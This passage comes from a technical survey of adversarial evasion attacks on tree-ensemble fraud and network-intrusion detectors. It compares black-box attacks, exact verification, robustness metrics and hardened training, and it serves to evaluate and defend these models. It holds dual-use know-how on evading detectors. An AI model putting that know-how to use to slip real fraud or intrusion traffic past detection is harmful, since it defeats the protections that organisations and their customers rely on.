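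The accuracies may also be too low, because the method never restores whole numbers or categories. Its budget interpolates between observed values, so an applicant can end up with 1.6 existing loans.

### How black-box attacks meet a jump

*ZOO* (2017), written for neural networks, estimates the slope in each feature by changing the input a little in both directions:

$$\hat g_j = \frac{f(x + h e_j) - f(x - h e_j)}{2h}, \qquad h = 0.0001$$

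where $f$ is the loss and $e_j$ changes only feature $j$. On a tree ensemble, this is 0 unless a split value lies within $h$ of the feature's current value. Applied to the running example's score, it gives 0 at a count of 3. Asking again gives the same 0, so a larger query budget doesn't help. At a count of 4, the score is 0.8 just above and −1.2 just below, so the estimated slope is 10,000. It points to the false evasion at 3.9999. A one-sided estimate that compares 4 only with 4.0001 gives 0 here too.

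A larger $h$ would solve part of the problem. With $h = 1$, the method compares neighboring whole numbers and becomes a crude version of the one-feature search.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the model's scores but doesn't estimate gradients. It moves features up or down by the whole budget, starting in random directions. It then repeatedly changes the directions for a random part of the input and keeps each change only if the loss improves. On images, that part is a square of neighboring pixels. Table columns have no natural neighbors, so there is no reason to group them into squares.

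If the attacker in the running example can change each feature by up to 4, Square Attack tries only amounts of 1 or 9 and counts of 0 or 7, since a count of −1 isn't valid. The combination $a = 1$, $n = 7$ evades the detector. The search can reach it by changing one feature from either $a = 1$, $n = 0$ or $a = 9$, $n = 7$. From $a = 9$, $n = 0$, changing either feature alone doesn't improve the score, so the search has to change both at once. Square Attack can also miss evasions between the ends of the allowed range, as can any search that tries only those ends.

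Some attacks see only the predicted class. For them, every model is a step function, including a neural network, so they have to cope with jumps anyway. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start from an input that already evades the model and use binary search to move it toward the original until it is close to the decision boundary. They then estimate which way the evading side lies from $B$ random directions $u_b$:

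$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

where $\phi$ is +1 if the changed input evades and −1 if it doesn't. The attack takes a step in the estimated direction and repeats the process. The convergence proof assumes a smooth score, which trees don't have. On a flat part of the boundary, the estimate still points the right way, but it needs many samples when there are many features. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright start with 100 samples per estimate and allow up to 25,000 queries per image.

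The attack in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) searches over directions instead of inputs. For each direction, it measures how far the input has to move before its class changes. This distance usually varies continuously with the direction, even when the model's output jumps, so the attack can estimate a gradient for it. On a boosted model for HIGGS, the average L2 distance fell from 0.346 after about 4,200 queries to 0.170 after about 29,600. Stopping at the smaller query budget would have made the model look twice as robust. The attack also treats every feature as continuous, so in the running example it would stop in the false region between counts of 3.5 and 4.0.

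*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the label-only approach to mixed feature types. The attack returns each changed value to its valid range, whole number or category before querying the model again, and the paper reports success rates above 90%. The attack's distance measure weights each feature by its estimated contribution to the prediction, so it doesn't translate directly into a budget ε.

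### ZOO and Square Attack on security data

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, July 2026) compared three black-box attacks on random forests and XGBoost models for four security data sets, one of phishing-page features and three of network traffic. The forests had 100 or 200 trees with a maximum depth of 8 or 12, and the XGBoost models had the same numbers of trees with a maximum depth of 5 or 6. All features were standardized, and the attacks could change each one by up to 0.3 standard deviations, with no rules on which inputs were valid.

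The table shows the robustness index, which is the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3. It covers 300 test records per data set, or 120 for HopSkipJump.

| Data set (features) | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing (48) | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
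| UNSW-NB15 (43) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, ZOO barely affected XGBoost, while Square Attack cut the model's index to 0.362. Over five random seeds, the gap between the two attacks on XGBoost averaged 0.53 to 0.58 on each data set and varied little. ZOO's weakness is consistent with Silva and colleagues' test on CatBoost, where it changed no predictions.

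A lack of queries doesn't explain ZOO's failure. On the phishing data, ZOO made 980 queries for each record and budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack. In separate tests, Rajhans and Khawarev increased the share of features ZOO estimated from 12% to 100% and the number of steps from 20 to 200. Neither change affected XGBoost's index on the phishing data. On UNSW-NB15, estimating more features lowered the index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack.

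They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's piecewise-constant output. That conclusion is too strong, because they varied the number of queries but not the size of the finite-difference step, which they don't report. A step large enough to cross splits would produce different model outputs.

Their explanation for the forests is also doubtful. They say averaging smooths a forest's boundary, but a forest's score is just as flat between splits. The forests here were deeper and probably had more distinct split values, so a small step was more likely to cross one. They also suggest, based on the NF-ToN-IoT result, that ZOO works better on forests with fewer features, but the lowest index for a forest is on HIKARI-2021, which has the most features.

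HopSkipJump's results are hard to interpret because it ran for only 8 rounds of 20 samples each. The original attack starts with 100 samples per round, so the indices on UNSW-NB15 and HIKARI-2021 may be high only because the search stopped too early.

### Could the changed phishing pages exist?

Rajhans and Khawarev describe the 48 phishing features as binary or ternary. If that were true of all of them, no valid change would fit the budget. A yes/no feature has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of ones, which is at most 0.5. The largest budget therefore allows a change of at most 0.15, while flipping the feature takes a change of 1. A feature with the values −1, 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1, so it could change by at most 0.3. The true robust accuracy would then equal the clean accuracy of 0.981, and ZOO's figure would be almost right, although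 the attack failed for a different reason.

The paper says elsewhere that some features take a wide range of values, and it names one that appears to be a percentage of hyperlinks. Such features could change within the budget. A count could also change, but only if its standard deviation is at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Some of Square Attack's evasions may therefore be valid, but the paper doesn't report how many.

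Where the two models place their splits may explain part of the gap between them, as it can for counts. If XGBoost splits a yes/no feature at the observed value 1.0, lowering a 1 to 0.99 sends the input down the left branch. A scikit-learn forest splits the same feature at 0.5, which a change of 0.15 can't reach. Rajhans and Khawarev's implementation of ZOO tests only values above the current one, so it would miss this jump, while Square Attack also tests lower values and would find it. Checking the split values and rounding the evasions would show how much of the gap remains.

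The network data have similar problems. In UNSW-NB15, the protocol, service and connection state are category codes stored as numbers, so a small change can produce a code that matches no category. In its section on realism, the paper also acknowledges that its attacks ignore relations between features, such as the limit that packet counts place on byte counts. The paper argues that an attacker can control most features of a phishing page, but this control doesn't make fractional values possible.

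In their discussion of limitations, Rajhans and Khawarev call their robustness values conservative upper bounds on how hard a realistic attack would be. The values aren't reliable as upper or lower bounds, because the attacks violate feature constraints and fail to find some evasions.

*FraudBench* ran Square Attack on XGBoost models for three financial data sets that have validity rules, then checked the changed records against those rules. Only 3%, 20% and 24% were valid in the three data sets.

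Another of the benchmark's tests shows that such a low share doesn't make a model safe. An attack on a neural network for loan data produced an average of 3.7 valid evasions when *FraudBench* applied the rules only at the end. When the attack repaired the loan installment after each step and changed only features a borrower controls, it produced about 2,832 within the same budget.

### Telling a failed attack from a robust model

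For a plain tree ensemble, there's little reason to rely on these attacks when Veritas can search the real trees. Smoothing is more useful when trees are part of a larger model. For example, *FraudBench* tests a model that averages the probabilities from XGBoost, a neural network and a logistic regression. A search over leaves can't handle the neural network, but a gradient can pass through all three once the trees are smoothed. Black-box attacks are useful for testing the complete deployed system, including its preprocessing, and for finding starting points for an exact search.

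When such an attack finds few evasions, the tester can check whether it works by widening the budget to cover every valid value. If some real record of the other class differs from the input only in features the attacker controls, an evasion must now exist, and an attack that still finds nothing has failed. The tester can also record how often the score changes during the search. If it never changes, the search has gained no information about the model. Adding queries alone is a poor test, because ZOO's flat results on XGBoost look the same as those of a search that has converged.

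The best check is to run an exact search on a sample of inputs and count how many of the vulnerable ones the attack misses. If the exact search finds valid evasions for 60 of 100 inputs and the attack finds them for only 45, the attack misses a quarter of the vulnerable inputs in that sample.

Running several attacks also helps, because the strongest one varies. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend Square Attack as the main test for tree ensembles, but HopSkipJump did far more damage to *FraudBench*'s XGBoost model for credit-card fraud. The model's area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranks fraud above legitimate payments, was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, where 1 is perfect. HopSkipJump minimizes the distance from the original input and has no fixed budget, so the comparison is fair only if both attacks stayed within the same limit. A tester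 should count an input as vulnerable if any attack finds a valid evasion within the budget. Comparing only the attacks' average accuracies would hide cases where each attack succeeds on different inputs.

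## Turning attack results into a robustness figure

For each input, a test ends with a confirmed evasion, a proof that none exists, or neither. A report has to condense these results into a few numbers, and the choice of measure can change which model looks safer. Ten test records for the three-tree detector show how much the usual measures differ. The first seven are fraud and the last three are legitimate. Distances are L∞ in raw units, with whole-number counts and without the guard step.

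| Record | Amount $a$ | Count $n$ | Flagged | Minimum evasion distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud 1 | 5 | 3 | yes | 4 |
| Fraud 2 | 5 | 4 | yes | 3 |
| Fraud 3 | 6 | 5 | yes | 2 |
| Fraud 4 | 3 | 6 | yes | 1 |
| Fraud 5 | 9 | 9 | yes | 4.8 |
| Fraud 6 | 2 | 1 | yes | 6 |
| Fraud 7 | 4.7 | 8 | yes | 0.5 |
| Legitimate 1 | 2 | 9 | no | 2.2 |
| Legitimate 2 | 4 | 7 | no | 0.2 |
| Legitimate 3 | 5 | 2 | yes | 0 (already wrong) |

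### What each measure hides

| Measure | Value here | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1 | 60% | what happens at any other budget |
| Curve at ε = 0, 1, 2, 4 | 90%, 60%, 50%, 20% | which inputs fail |
| Robustness index up to ε = 4 | 0.52 | the shape of the curve |
| Mean minimum distance | 2.37 | how many inputs are easy to evade |
| Median minimum distance | 2.1 | how easy the weaker half is |
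| Detection rate at ε = 1 | 5 of 7, or 71% | attacks on legitimate records |

Robust accuracy at one budget is the easiest measure to compute, because it needs only a yes-or-no result for each input. But changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose half of model P's inputs have a minimum adversarial distance of 1 and the other half have 5, while all of model Q's have 2. At ε = 1.5, robust accuracy is 100% for Q and 50% for P. At ε = 3, it drops to 0% for Q and stays at 50% for P.

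Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found many such reversals among image classifiers trained to resist attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking when the budget changed. They recommend the whole curve, which follows directly from the minimum distances $r_i$ of the $N$ test inputs:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i > \varepsilon]$$

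A misclassified input has $r_i = 0$, so the curve starts at the clean accuracy.

The robustness index that Rajhans and Khawarev use is the average height of this curve up to a maximum budget. Each input adds $1/N$ to the curve until the budget reaches $r_i$, so the index is also a capped mean distance:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\min(r_i,\, \varepsilon_{\max})}{\varepsilon_{\max}}$$

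The index therefore still depends on the maximum budget chosen. For the ten records, it is 0.77 up to ε = 1 and 0.52 up to ε = 4. Changing the maximum can also reverse a ranking. Up to ε = 2, Q's index is 1 and P's is 0.75, but up to ε = 5, Q's is 0.4 and P's is 0.6. Rajhans and Khawarev warn that indices are comparable only when computed up to the same maximum.

They compute the area from ten budgets with the trapezoid rule, which draws straight lines between the measured points. For a curve that never rises, the result can be off by up to about 0.05 on their grid, because the real curve may drop anywhere between two points. If the minimum distance for each input is known, the right-hand side of the formula can be computed without a grid.

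On tabular data, the mean distance becomes infinite if the rules leave even one input without a valid evasion, because that input's distance is infinite. The median stays finite as long as this happens to fewer than half of the inputs, and the index stays finite because of the cap.

Averaging only over successful attacks avoids the infinite values but can make a stronger attack look weaker. In the CatBoost test by Silva and colleagues, HSJA found about four times as many evasions as the Boundary Attack but had a higher median distance, perhaps because it succeeded on harder inputs.

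The detection rate counts only the attacks that should be flagged, so it suits settings where nobody wants to trigger a false alarm. It is easy to inflate on its own, since with a threshold of −2 the example detector would flag every record and no fraudster could evade it at any budget. Testers therefore fix the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that the model flags, and report detection at the threshold that gives this rate. The false-positive rate can still drift after the threshold is set. When Zaro set a threshold for 1% false alarms on earlier network traffic, the forest flagged 1.6% of later legitimate traffic and XGBoost flagged 1.4%.

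### Papers divide by different numbers

Papers define "robust accuracy" differently. It can mean the share of all test inputs that are classified correctly and have no evasion within the budget. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, instead divides the number of adversarial examples that the model still classifies correctly by the number generated. This ratio is 0 for every model if the attack outputs only its successes. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses the term for accuracy on the positive class alone, which is closer to a detection rate.

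*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) attacks its models with CaFA and reports accuracy only on the inputs that satisfy the mined rules. If 60 of 100 inputs satisfy them and the model classifies 45 of those correctly, the reported accuracy is 75%. Whether the model withstands attack on the other 40 is unknown, so the share of all 100 inputs that withstood the attack could be anything from 45% to 85%. If the excluded inputs differ from model to model, the reported figures also describe different test sets.

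### Undecided inputs give a range

Suppose a tester attacks 200 correctly classified inputs at one budget. The searches find valid evasions for 150, prove 30 robust and leave 20 undecided. The 30 proofs show that at least 15% are robust, and the 150 evasions show that at most 25% are. With $P$ proofs, $E$ evasions and $U$ undecided inputs out of $N$, the range is

$$\frac{P}{N} \;\leq\; \text{share robust} \;\leq\; \frac{P + U}{N} = 1 - \frac{E}{N}$$

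Leaving out the undecided inputs would give a seemingly more precise figure of 30 of 180, or 16.7%, but it would assume that they are robust as often as the others. There is little reason to expect this, since the search had the most trouble with them.

These percentages are based on correctly classified inputs. If the tester drew 220 records to get 200 correct ones, the robust accuracy is between 30/220 (13.6%) and 50/220 (22.7%).

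The range is also limited to the sampled records. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that a proof covers only the specific inputs tested. With 200 inputs, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points at the lower end and 6 at the upper end, so the share among all correctly classified records could be roughly 10% to 31%. More computing narrows the 15%-to-25% range but doesn't reduce the margin of error, which requires more inputs.

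If the inputs are in random order, a tester can drop those that the search never started, but has to keep every input that it started and failed to settle. In the six-hour runs by Cascioli and colleagues, the integer program ran out of time on six of the ten random forests, skipping between 61% and 94% of the 10,000 inputs. Counting 94% as undecided would make the range uselessly wide. But if the order was random, the roughly 570 inputs that the program reached in that case are a random sample, and a proportion estimated from them has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

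For minimum distances, each input has a lower and an upper bound instead of a yes-or-no result. Averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately gives a range for the mean distance, and plotting each set gives two curves with the true curve between them. Whole-number features help to close the gap between the bounds. Devos and colleagues ran Veritas on 1,260 pairs of a digit image and a target class, and in 99% of cases the proof and the evasion left only one possible whole-number distance.

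### The test from start to finish

1. **Fix the decision threshold.** The tester sets it on validation data, together with the valid inputs, the distance and the budgets. Choosing any of these after seeing attack results makes it possible to pick a flattering figure.
2. **Sample the inputs.** They should come at random from data the model hasn't seen. If the tester takes equal numbers from rare and common classes, the final figure needs weights to match the real mix. Misclassified inputs count as failures and need no attack.
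3. **Run a fast attack.** A leaf-tuple or split-by-split search usually finds most of the evasions in a small part of the total time.
4. **Run an exact search on the survivors.** Each search gets a time limit.
5. **Re-score every evasion** with the deployed model, including its preprocessing.
6. **Check validity.** Every changed record has to satisfy all the rules, including any that the search left out. If an evasion from the fast attack fails this step or the previous one, the input goes to the exact search. If one from the exact search fails and a repeat doesn't settle it, the input is undecided.
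7. **Report both bounds**, with the numbers of evasions, proofs and undecided inputs.

In the example with 200 inputs, suppose the fast attack returns 142 evasions, four of which break a validity rule. That leaves 138 confirmed evasions and 62 inputs for the exact search. The exact search finds evasions for 12 of those inputs and proves that 30 are robust. Without it, the tester could have said only that at most 31% of the 200 inputs were robust.

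A quick proof can shorten step 4. It uses only the first bound that Veritas computes, the sum of each tree's lowest reachable leaf value. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compared this bound with the integer program on ordinary boosted trees of depth 4:

| Data set | L∞ budget | Robust accuracy, quick proof | Robust accuracy, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
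| Traffic signs, speed 100 against roadworks | 8/255 | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 38.3% | 44.8% |
| COD-RNA | 0.025 | 52.9% | 62.4% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 0% | 10.4% |

The quick proof was orders of magnitude faster than the exact search. It proved robustness for almost every robust input on the traffic signs, but for none on MNIST. It takes so little time that there's no reason to skip it, but any input it fails to prove robust still needs the exact search.

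Combining several attacks input by input can lower the upper bound on the robust share. If two attacks each succeed on 60 of 100 inputs, and 40 of those inputs are the same, then 80 inputs are vulnerable. The upper bound is then 20%, compared with 40% from either attack alone. For distances, the tester takes the smallest one that any attack found for each input.

### Signs of a faulty test

A high robustness figure can come from a robust model or from a weak attack, as with ZOO's results on XGBoost. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists checks that help to distinguish the two, but warns that passing them all doesn't make a test sound. The checks were written mainly for neural networks, so some need adjusting for trees.

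Measured robustness should never rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. It can rise, however, if a search tries only the ends of each interval. In the ties-left version of the example detector, such a search starting from a count of 3 finds the evasion at 4 with a budget of 1 but misses it with a budget of 2. Counting each evasion at all larger budgets as well stops the curve from rising, but the search may still be missing other evasions.

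Random noise of the same size should succeed less often than the attack. If their success rates match, the attack may be gaining nothing from its access to the model, or the model may be robust enough that neither finds many adversarial examples. An exact search is needed before drawing either conclusion.

Rajhans and Khawarev found that a one-step attack on a neural network for the UNSW-NB15 traffic data brought the index down to 0.713, while ten steps of 0.005 left it at 0.776, even though an attack with more steps should be stronger. Those ten steps can move a feature by at most 0.05, a sixth of the largest budget. With steps of 0.1, the index fell to 0.674.

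If doubling the number of steps or restarts finds many more evasions, the search stopped too early. Finding few more doesn't prove that the search was adequate, as ZOO's flat results showed.

For tree ensembles, three further checks use the proofs and the scores:

- A valid, confirmed evasion of an input that the exact search "proved" robust shows that the proof is wrong or that the two searches followed different rules.
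- At a budget of 0, robust accuracy has to equal clean accuracy. A difference suggests that the attack program computes the wrong scores, for example because it omits the base score.
- A longer time limit should turn undecided inputs into evasions or proofs, and should never change a result that was already settled.

### Two tree ensembles for detecting network attacks

In a November 2026 study, Zaro applied most of this procedure to intrusion detection, using a corrected release of the public benchmark CIC-IDS2017. The benchmark consists of network flows, each a statistical summary of one exchange between two computers. After cleaning, the dataset had 1.7 million flows with 82 numeric features each. Zaro trained a random forest of 100 trees, an XGBoost model of 300 trees with depth 8, and two neural networks, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

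Each model's threshold is the score that 1% of legitimate validation flows exceed. At this threshold, both tree ensembles detected nearly all unaltered attacks from the six families in the training data, such as denial of service and password guessing. Zaro calls these rates ceilings because flows from the same attack session can be in both the training and the test data.

The attacker can change 42 of the 82 features, including the number, size and timing of the packets it sends and the total duration. The other 40, such as reply statistics, protocol fields and connection flags, stay fixed. On the study's log scale, a step of ε = 0.05 lets the median feature grow by a factor of 1.18, and a step of ε = 0.5 by a factor of 5. Zaro treats 0.5 as a stress test and bases the main robustness figure on budgets up to 0.2. The clipping, rounding and ordering rules described earlier apply after each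 change.

A black-box search that tried only the two ends of each interval barely affected the trees, and more than doubling its passes from two to five changed almost nothing. Zaro then ran the split-aware coordinate search, followed by the integer program, with up to 200 flows per attack family and seed. The table shows detection rates:

| Model and budget | Split-aware search | Exact search, at least | Exact search, at most |
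|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, ε = 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| XGBoost, ε = 0.2 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Forest, ε = 0.5 | 99.3% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost, ε = 0.5 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The solver's 55 confirmed evasions and 49 undecided flows are totals over both models, both budgets and all seeds. Both counts are small compared with the about 20,600 searches that the sampling limits allow.

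In three of the four rows, the split-aware search has a detection rate below the exact search's lower bound. That is impossible if both searches used the same flows, rules and denominator, and Zaro doesn't explain it. The exact search may have left out flows that the models already missed without an attack, or rounding and reordering may have moved some values outside the budget in the split-aware search. The gaps are at most 0.3 points, so they don't change the overall result, but they make the last decimal of the "certified" rates doubtful.

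### Most of the changed flows were inconsistent

Zaro also checked eight identities that the flow-measuring software guarantees, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. Every unaltered test flow satisfied them. After the attacks, 74% to 93% of the changed flows broke an identity involving a changed feature, depending on the attack and budget. Even at ε = 0.05, the share was 74% to 81%. Most of the changed flows were therefore internally inconsistent, even after rounding and ordering.

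Zaro repeated several of the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. With this recalculation, detection under the black-box search at ε = 0.5 was 99.7% for the forest (previously 99.8%) and 99.4% for XGBoost (previously 99.3%). Zaro didn't rerun the split-aware search or the integer program.

The lower bounds on detection still hold, as they do whenever a validity rule is missing. But the 55 evasions may include flows that no network could produce, so the upper bounds could be too low.

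Freezing the replies is a greater risk to the proofs. An attacker who sends more packets will often receive more replies, which would change features that the program holds fixed, and the proofs don't cover those combinations. Zaro acknowledges that only generating real traffic would show which flows are possible.

### Why the trees held up here but not on MNIST

Kantchelian and colleagues found that tree ensembles were the least robust of seven kinds of model on MNIST, and Zaro didn't expect the trees to do so well on network traffic. The integer program showed that few evasions exist within the rules of the test, so the result can't be explained by the simpler searches being too weak to find them.

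Zaro suggests that the reason may be that many splits use reply and flag features, which the attacker can't change, but says this is unverified. Rerunning the integer program with all 82 features free would test this. If it found many more evasions, the frozen features would be protecting the model.

On MNIST, the attacker can change every pixel, and the splits are easy to cross. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* plotted the split values of an ordinary boosted model that classifies 2s and 6s and found many of them close to 0 or 1. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are 0 or 1, so a tiny change in brightness can move many of them across a split.

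Results on other traffic data also suggest that the rules contributed to Zaro's result. When Square Attack could change every feature without following validity rules, it pushed the indices of Rajhans and Khawarev's tree ensembles below 0.5 on all three network data sets. Trees are therefore probably not robust on network traffic in general. But Rajhans and Khawarev's data, feature scale and decision threshold also differed from Zaro's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the frozen features.

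The threshold, set from the highest-scoring 1% of legitimate flows, could matter too. If known attacks score far above it, an attacker has to change which leaves a flow reaches in many trees at once. Measuring the gap between each flow's score and the threshold would show whether they do.

### Robustness to known attacks and detection of new ones

Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones. To check whether this worked, Zaro retrained each model without one attack family and measured how many unaltered flows of that family it detected, again at a threshold set for 1% false alarms.

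| Family left out of training | Forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% |
| Web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% |

The averages are far below the 99.7% that both models reached in the robustness test. Some rows are also unstable. The forest detected over 80% of unseen port scans with two seeds and about 25% with the other three. The web-attack row is based on only 32 flows per seed. Weighting the families by their number of flows raises the averages to 85.1% and 70.0%, because the two denial-of-service families are the largest and the easiest to detect.

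The two tests cover different parts of the input space. A robustness figure describes the neighborhoods of inputs like those in the test set, while a new kind of attack can lie far outside them. In the running example, suppose a new fraud consists of many tiny payments, with $a = 1$ and $n = 9$. Its score is −1.0, so the detector misses it even if the fraudster doesn't try to evade detection. Even a proof that all seven known fraud records are robust would not have revealed this.

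Robustness didn't help in choosing between the two tree ensembles either, because both had the same figure. The forest, however, detected almost twice the share of unseen families that XGBoost did on average. On a second data set from 2018, the forest detected 83.3% of unseen families and XGBoost 71.0%, while both kept detection above 99% under attacks with budgets up to 0.2.

Measures that average over all thresholds can hide poor detection at the threshold in use. For unseen port scans, XGBoost had an area under the ROC curve of 0.949, meaning it ranked a random port scan above a random legitimate flow about 95% of the time. Yet it flagged only 10% of the scans, because most scored below the top 1% of legitimate traffic. Zaro therefore recommends reporting detection of unseen families at a fixed false-positive rate, separately from robustness and with the result for each seed.

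## Testing models trained to resist attack

A developer whose model is easy to evade can retrain it to resist attack, which is called hardening. The tester then has to measure how much harder the new model is to evade. The tester can use the same attacks, because a hardened tree ensemble is still a sum of leaf values. But the tester is now comparing two models, and an attack can get much closer to the true minimum distance on one than on the other.

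### Adding evasions to the training data

Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted digit classifier with a method they call adversarial boosting. Before each new tree, their one-feature search changes up to 28 pixels in every training image to push the score as far as it can toward the wrong class. The next tree trains on both the original and the changed images, all with their correct labels. Each round replaces the changed images with new ones, so the training set never more than doubles.

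The hardened model needed trees of depth 6 instead of 4 to reach an acceptable error. It then misclassified four of the 1,990 test images, compared with five for the ordinary boosted model. The training had targeted L0 distance, and the hardened model was harder to evade under L0 than the support vector machine, which had previously been the hardest. But it was easier to evade than the ordinary boosted model under L1, L2 and L∞.

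The ordinary model's distances are exact, but the solver couldn't finish on the hardened model within an hour, so that model's distances are only upper bounds. The L0 gain could therefore be overstated, while the losses under the other three distances are at least as large as reported.

The result is probably mixed because L0 doesn't measure how much a pixel's value changes. Training on L0 examples makes the model less reliant on a few pixels but does little to discourage splits that a tiny change can cross. In their paper on robust trees, Chen and colleagues suggest that this training is also weak because each round's examples are used to train only later trees. The first trees are never trained on these examples and stay in the final model.

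### Choosing splits by their worst case

Chen and colleagues therefore build resistance into every split. An ordinary training program gives each candidate split a score $S$ for how much it improves the predictions, and picks the best. Robust splitting assumes that an attacker can first move every training example by up to ε, and picks the split with the best worst-case score:

$$\max_{j,\,\tau}\; \min_{\text{moves of at most } \varepsilon} S(j, \tau)$$

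where $j$ is the feature and $\tau$ the split value. In one of their illustrations, a split classifies eight of ten points correctly, but all ten points lie so close to it that an attacker could get every one misclassified. A split on the other feature gets only seven right, but keeps all seven under attack. Ordinary training picks the first split and robust splitting the second.

Only examples within ε of the split value can change sides. If there are $m$ of them, the attacker has $2^m$ ways to distribute them, which is too many to check for every candidate split. For boosted trees, the method tries four: leave the examples where they are, move them all left, move them all right, or swap the two sides. It uses the lowest of the four scores to approximate the worst case, although the real worst case may be lower.

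The table shows the average L∞ distance to the nearest evasion for five data sets on which the exact integer program finished. All features run from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the gain as measured by the exact program and by the black-box attack that searches over directions.

| Data set | Training ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, hardened | Distance, ordinary | Distance, hardened | Gain, exact | Gain, black-box |
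|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 | 2.0× | 1.9× |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 | 2.4× | 2.3× |
| COD-RNA | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 | 1.2× | 1.15× |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 | 4.9× | 2.4× |

Training a model with a given ε doesn't guarantee that it will resist attacks within that distance. On diabetes, COD-RNA and ijcnn1, the hardened model's average adversarial distance is less than 60% of the training ε. Reporting that a model was "trained with ε = 0.2" therefore doesn't show how robust it is.

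Unlike adversarial boosting, robust splitting also helped under distances it hadn't targeted. On the MNIST task, the exact L1 distance rose by a factor of 2.6 and the exact L2 distance by a factor of 4.3. This makes sense because an evasion's L1 and L2 distances are never smaller than its L∞ distance, so raising the minimum L∞ distance also raises the lower bound on the other two. A high L0 distance doesn't ensure high L1 or L2 distances, since 30 pixels could each change by only 0.001.

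### Hardening against an attacker's costs

Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the uniform ε with the cost-based limits described earlier, which differ by feature and direction. They also replaced the four cases with a search that goes through the examples that could cross the split and assigns each to whichever side makes the split worse. The search found a better solution to the worst-case problem than the four cases in 93% of comparisons on average.

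They first tested the search with a uniform ε on four benchmark data sets. For boosted trees trained with the search, the minimum L∞ distance was on average 2.78 times that for ordinarily trained models and 1.25 times that for models trained with the four-case method. For random forests, the factors were 3.52 and 1.7. In the forest tests, they used validation accuracy to choose the number of trees and the depth separately for each training method, so that no method was tested with settings tuned for another.

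The Twitter spam experiments included 19 models trained with different cost limits. The best one raised the minimum cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of the ordinary model, as measured by an integer program that minimizes total cost. Wider limits generally lowered accuracy and raised the false-positive rate, and didn't always add robustness.

The factor of 10.6 depends on the cost weights used in the test, and two of these hardened models swapped ranks when the weights changed. The factor is also the best of 19 results. A tester who picks the best of many hardened models should measure its gain again on inputs not used to choose it.

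### Ensembles built for fast verification

In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) restrict training so that the finished model is easy to check. They define an ensemble's spread as the smallest distance between two split values for the same feature in different trees. An ensemble is "large-spread" for a budget $k$ if its spread is greater than $2k$.

This condition means that an attacker can use each feature against at most one tree. To cross a split at $\tau$, the feature's original value must lie within $k$ of $\tau$. A value can lie within $k$ of splits at $\tau$ and $\tau'$ in two different trees only if the splits are at most $2k$ apart, which the condition rules out. Suppose two trees split a feature at 3 and at 10. With a budget of 3, a value of 5 can cross the first split but not the second. With a budget of 4, a value of 6.5 could cross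 either split but not both at once, so the attacker's choice in one tree would limit the choice in the other.

In a large-spread ensemble, the changes that redirect different trees therefore involve different features. Under L∞, these changes don't compete for budget either, because the distance is the largest single change and not the sum. The attacker can pick the worst reachable leaf in every tree independently:

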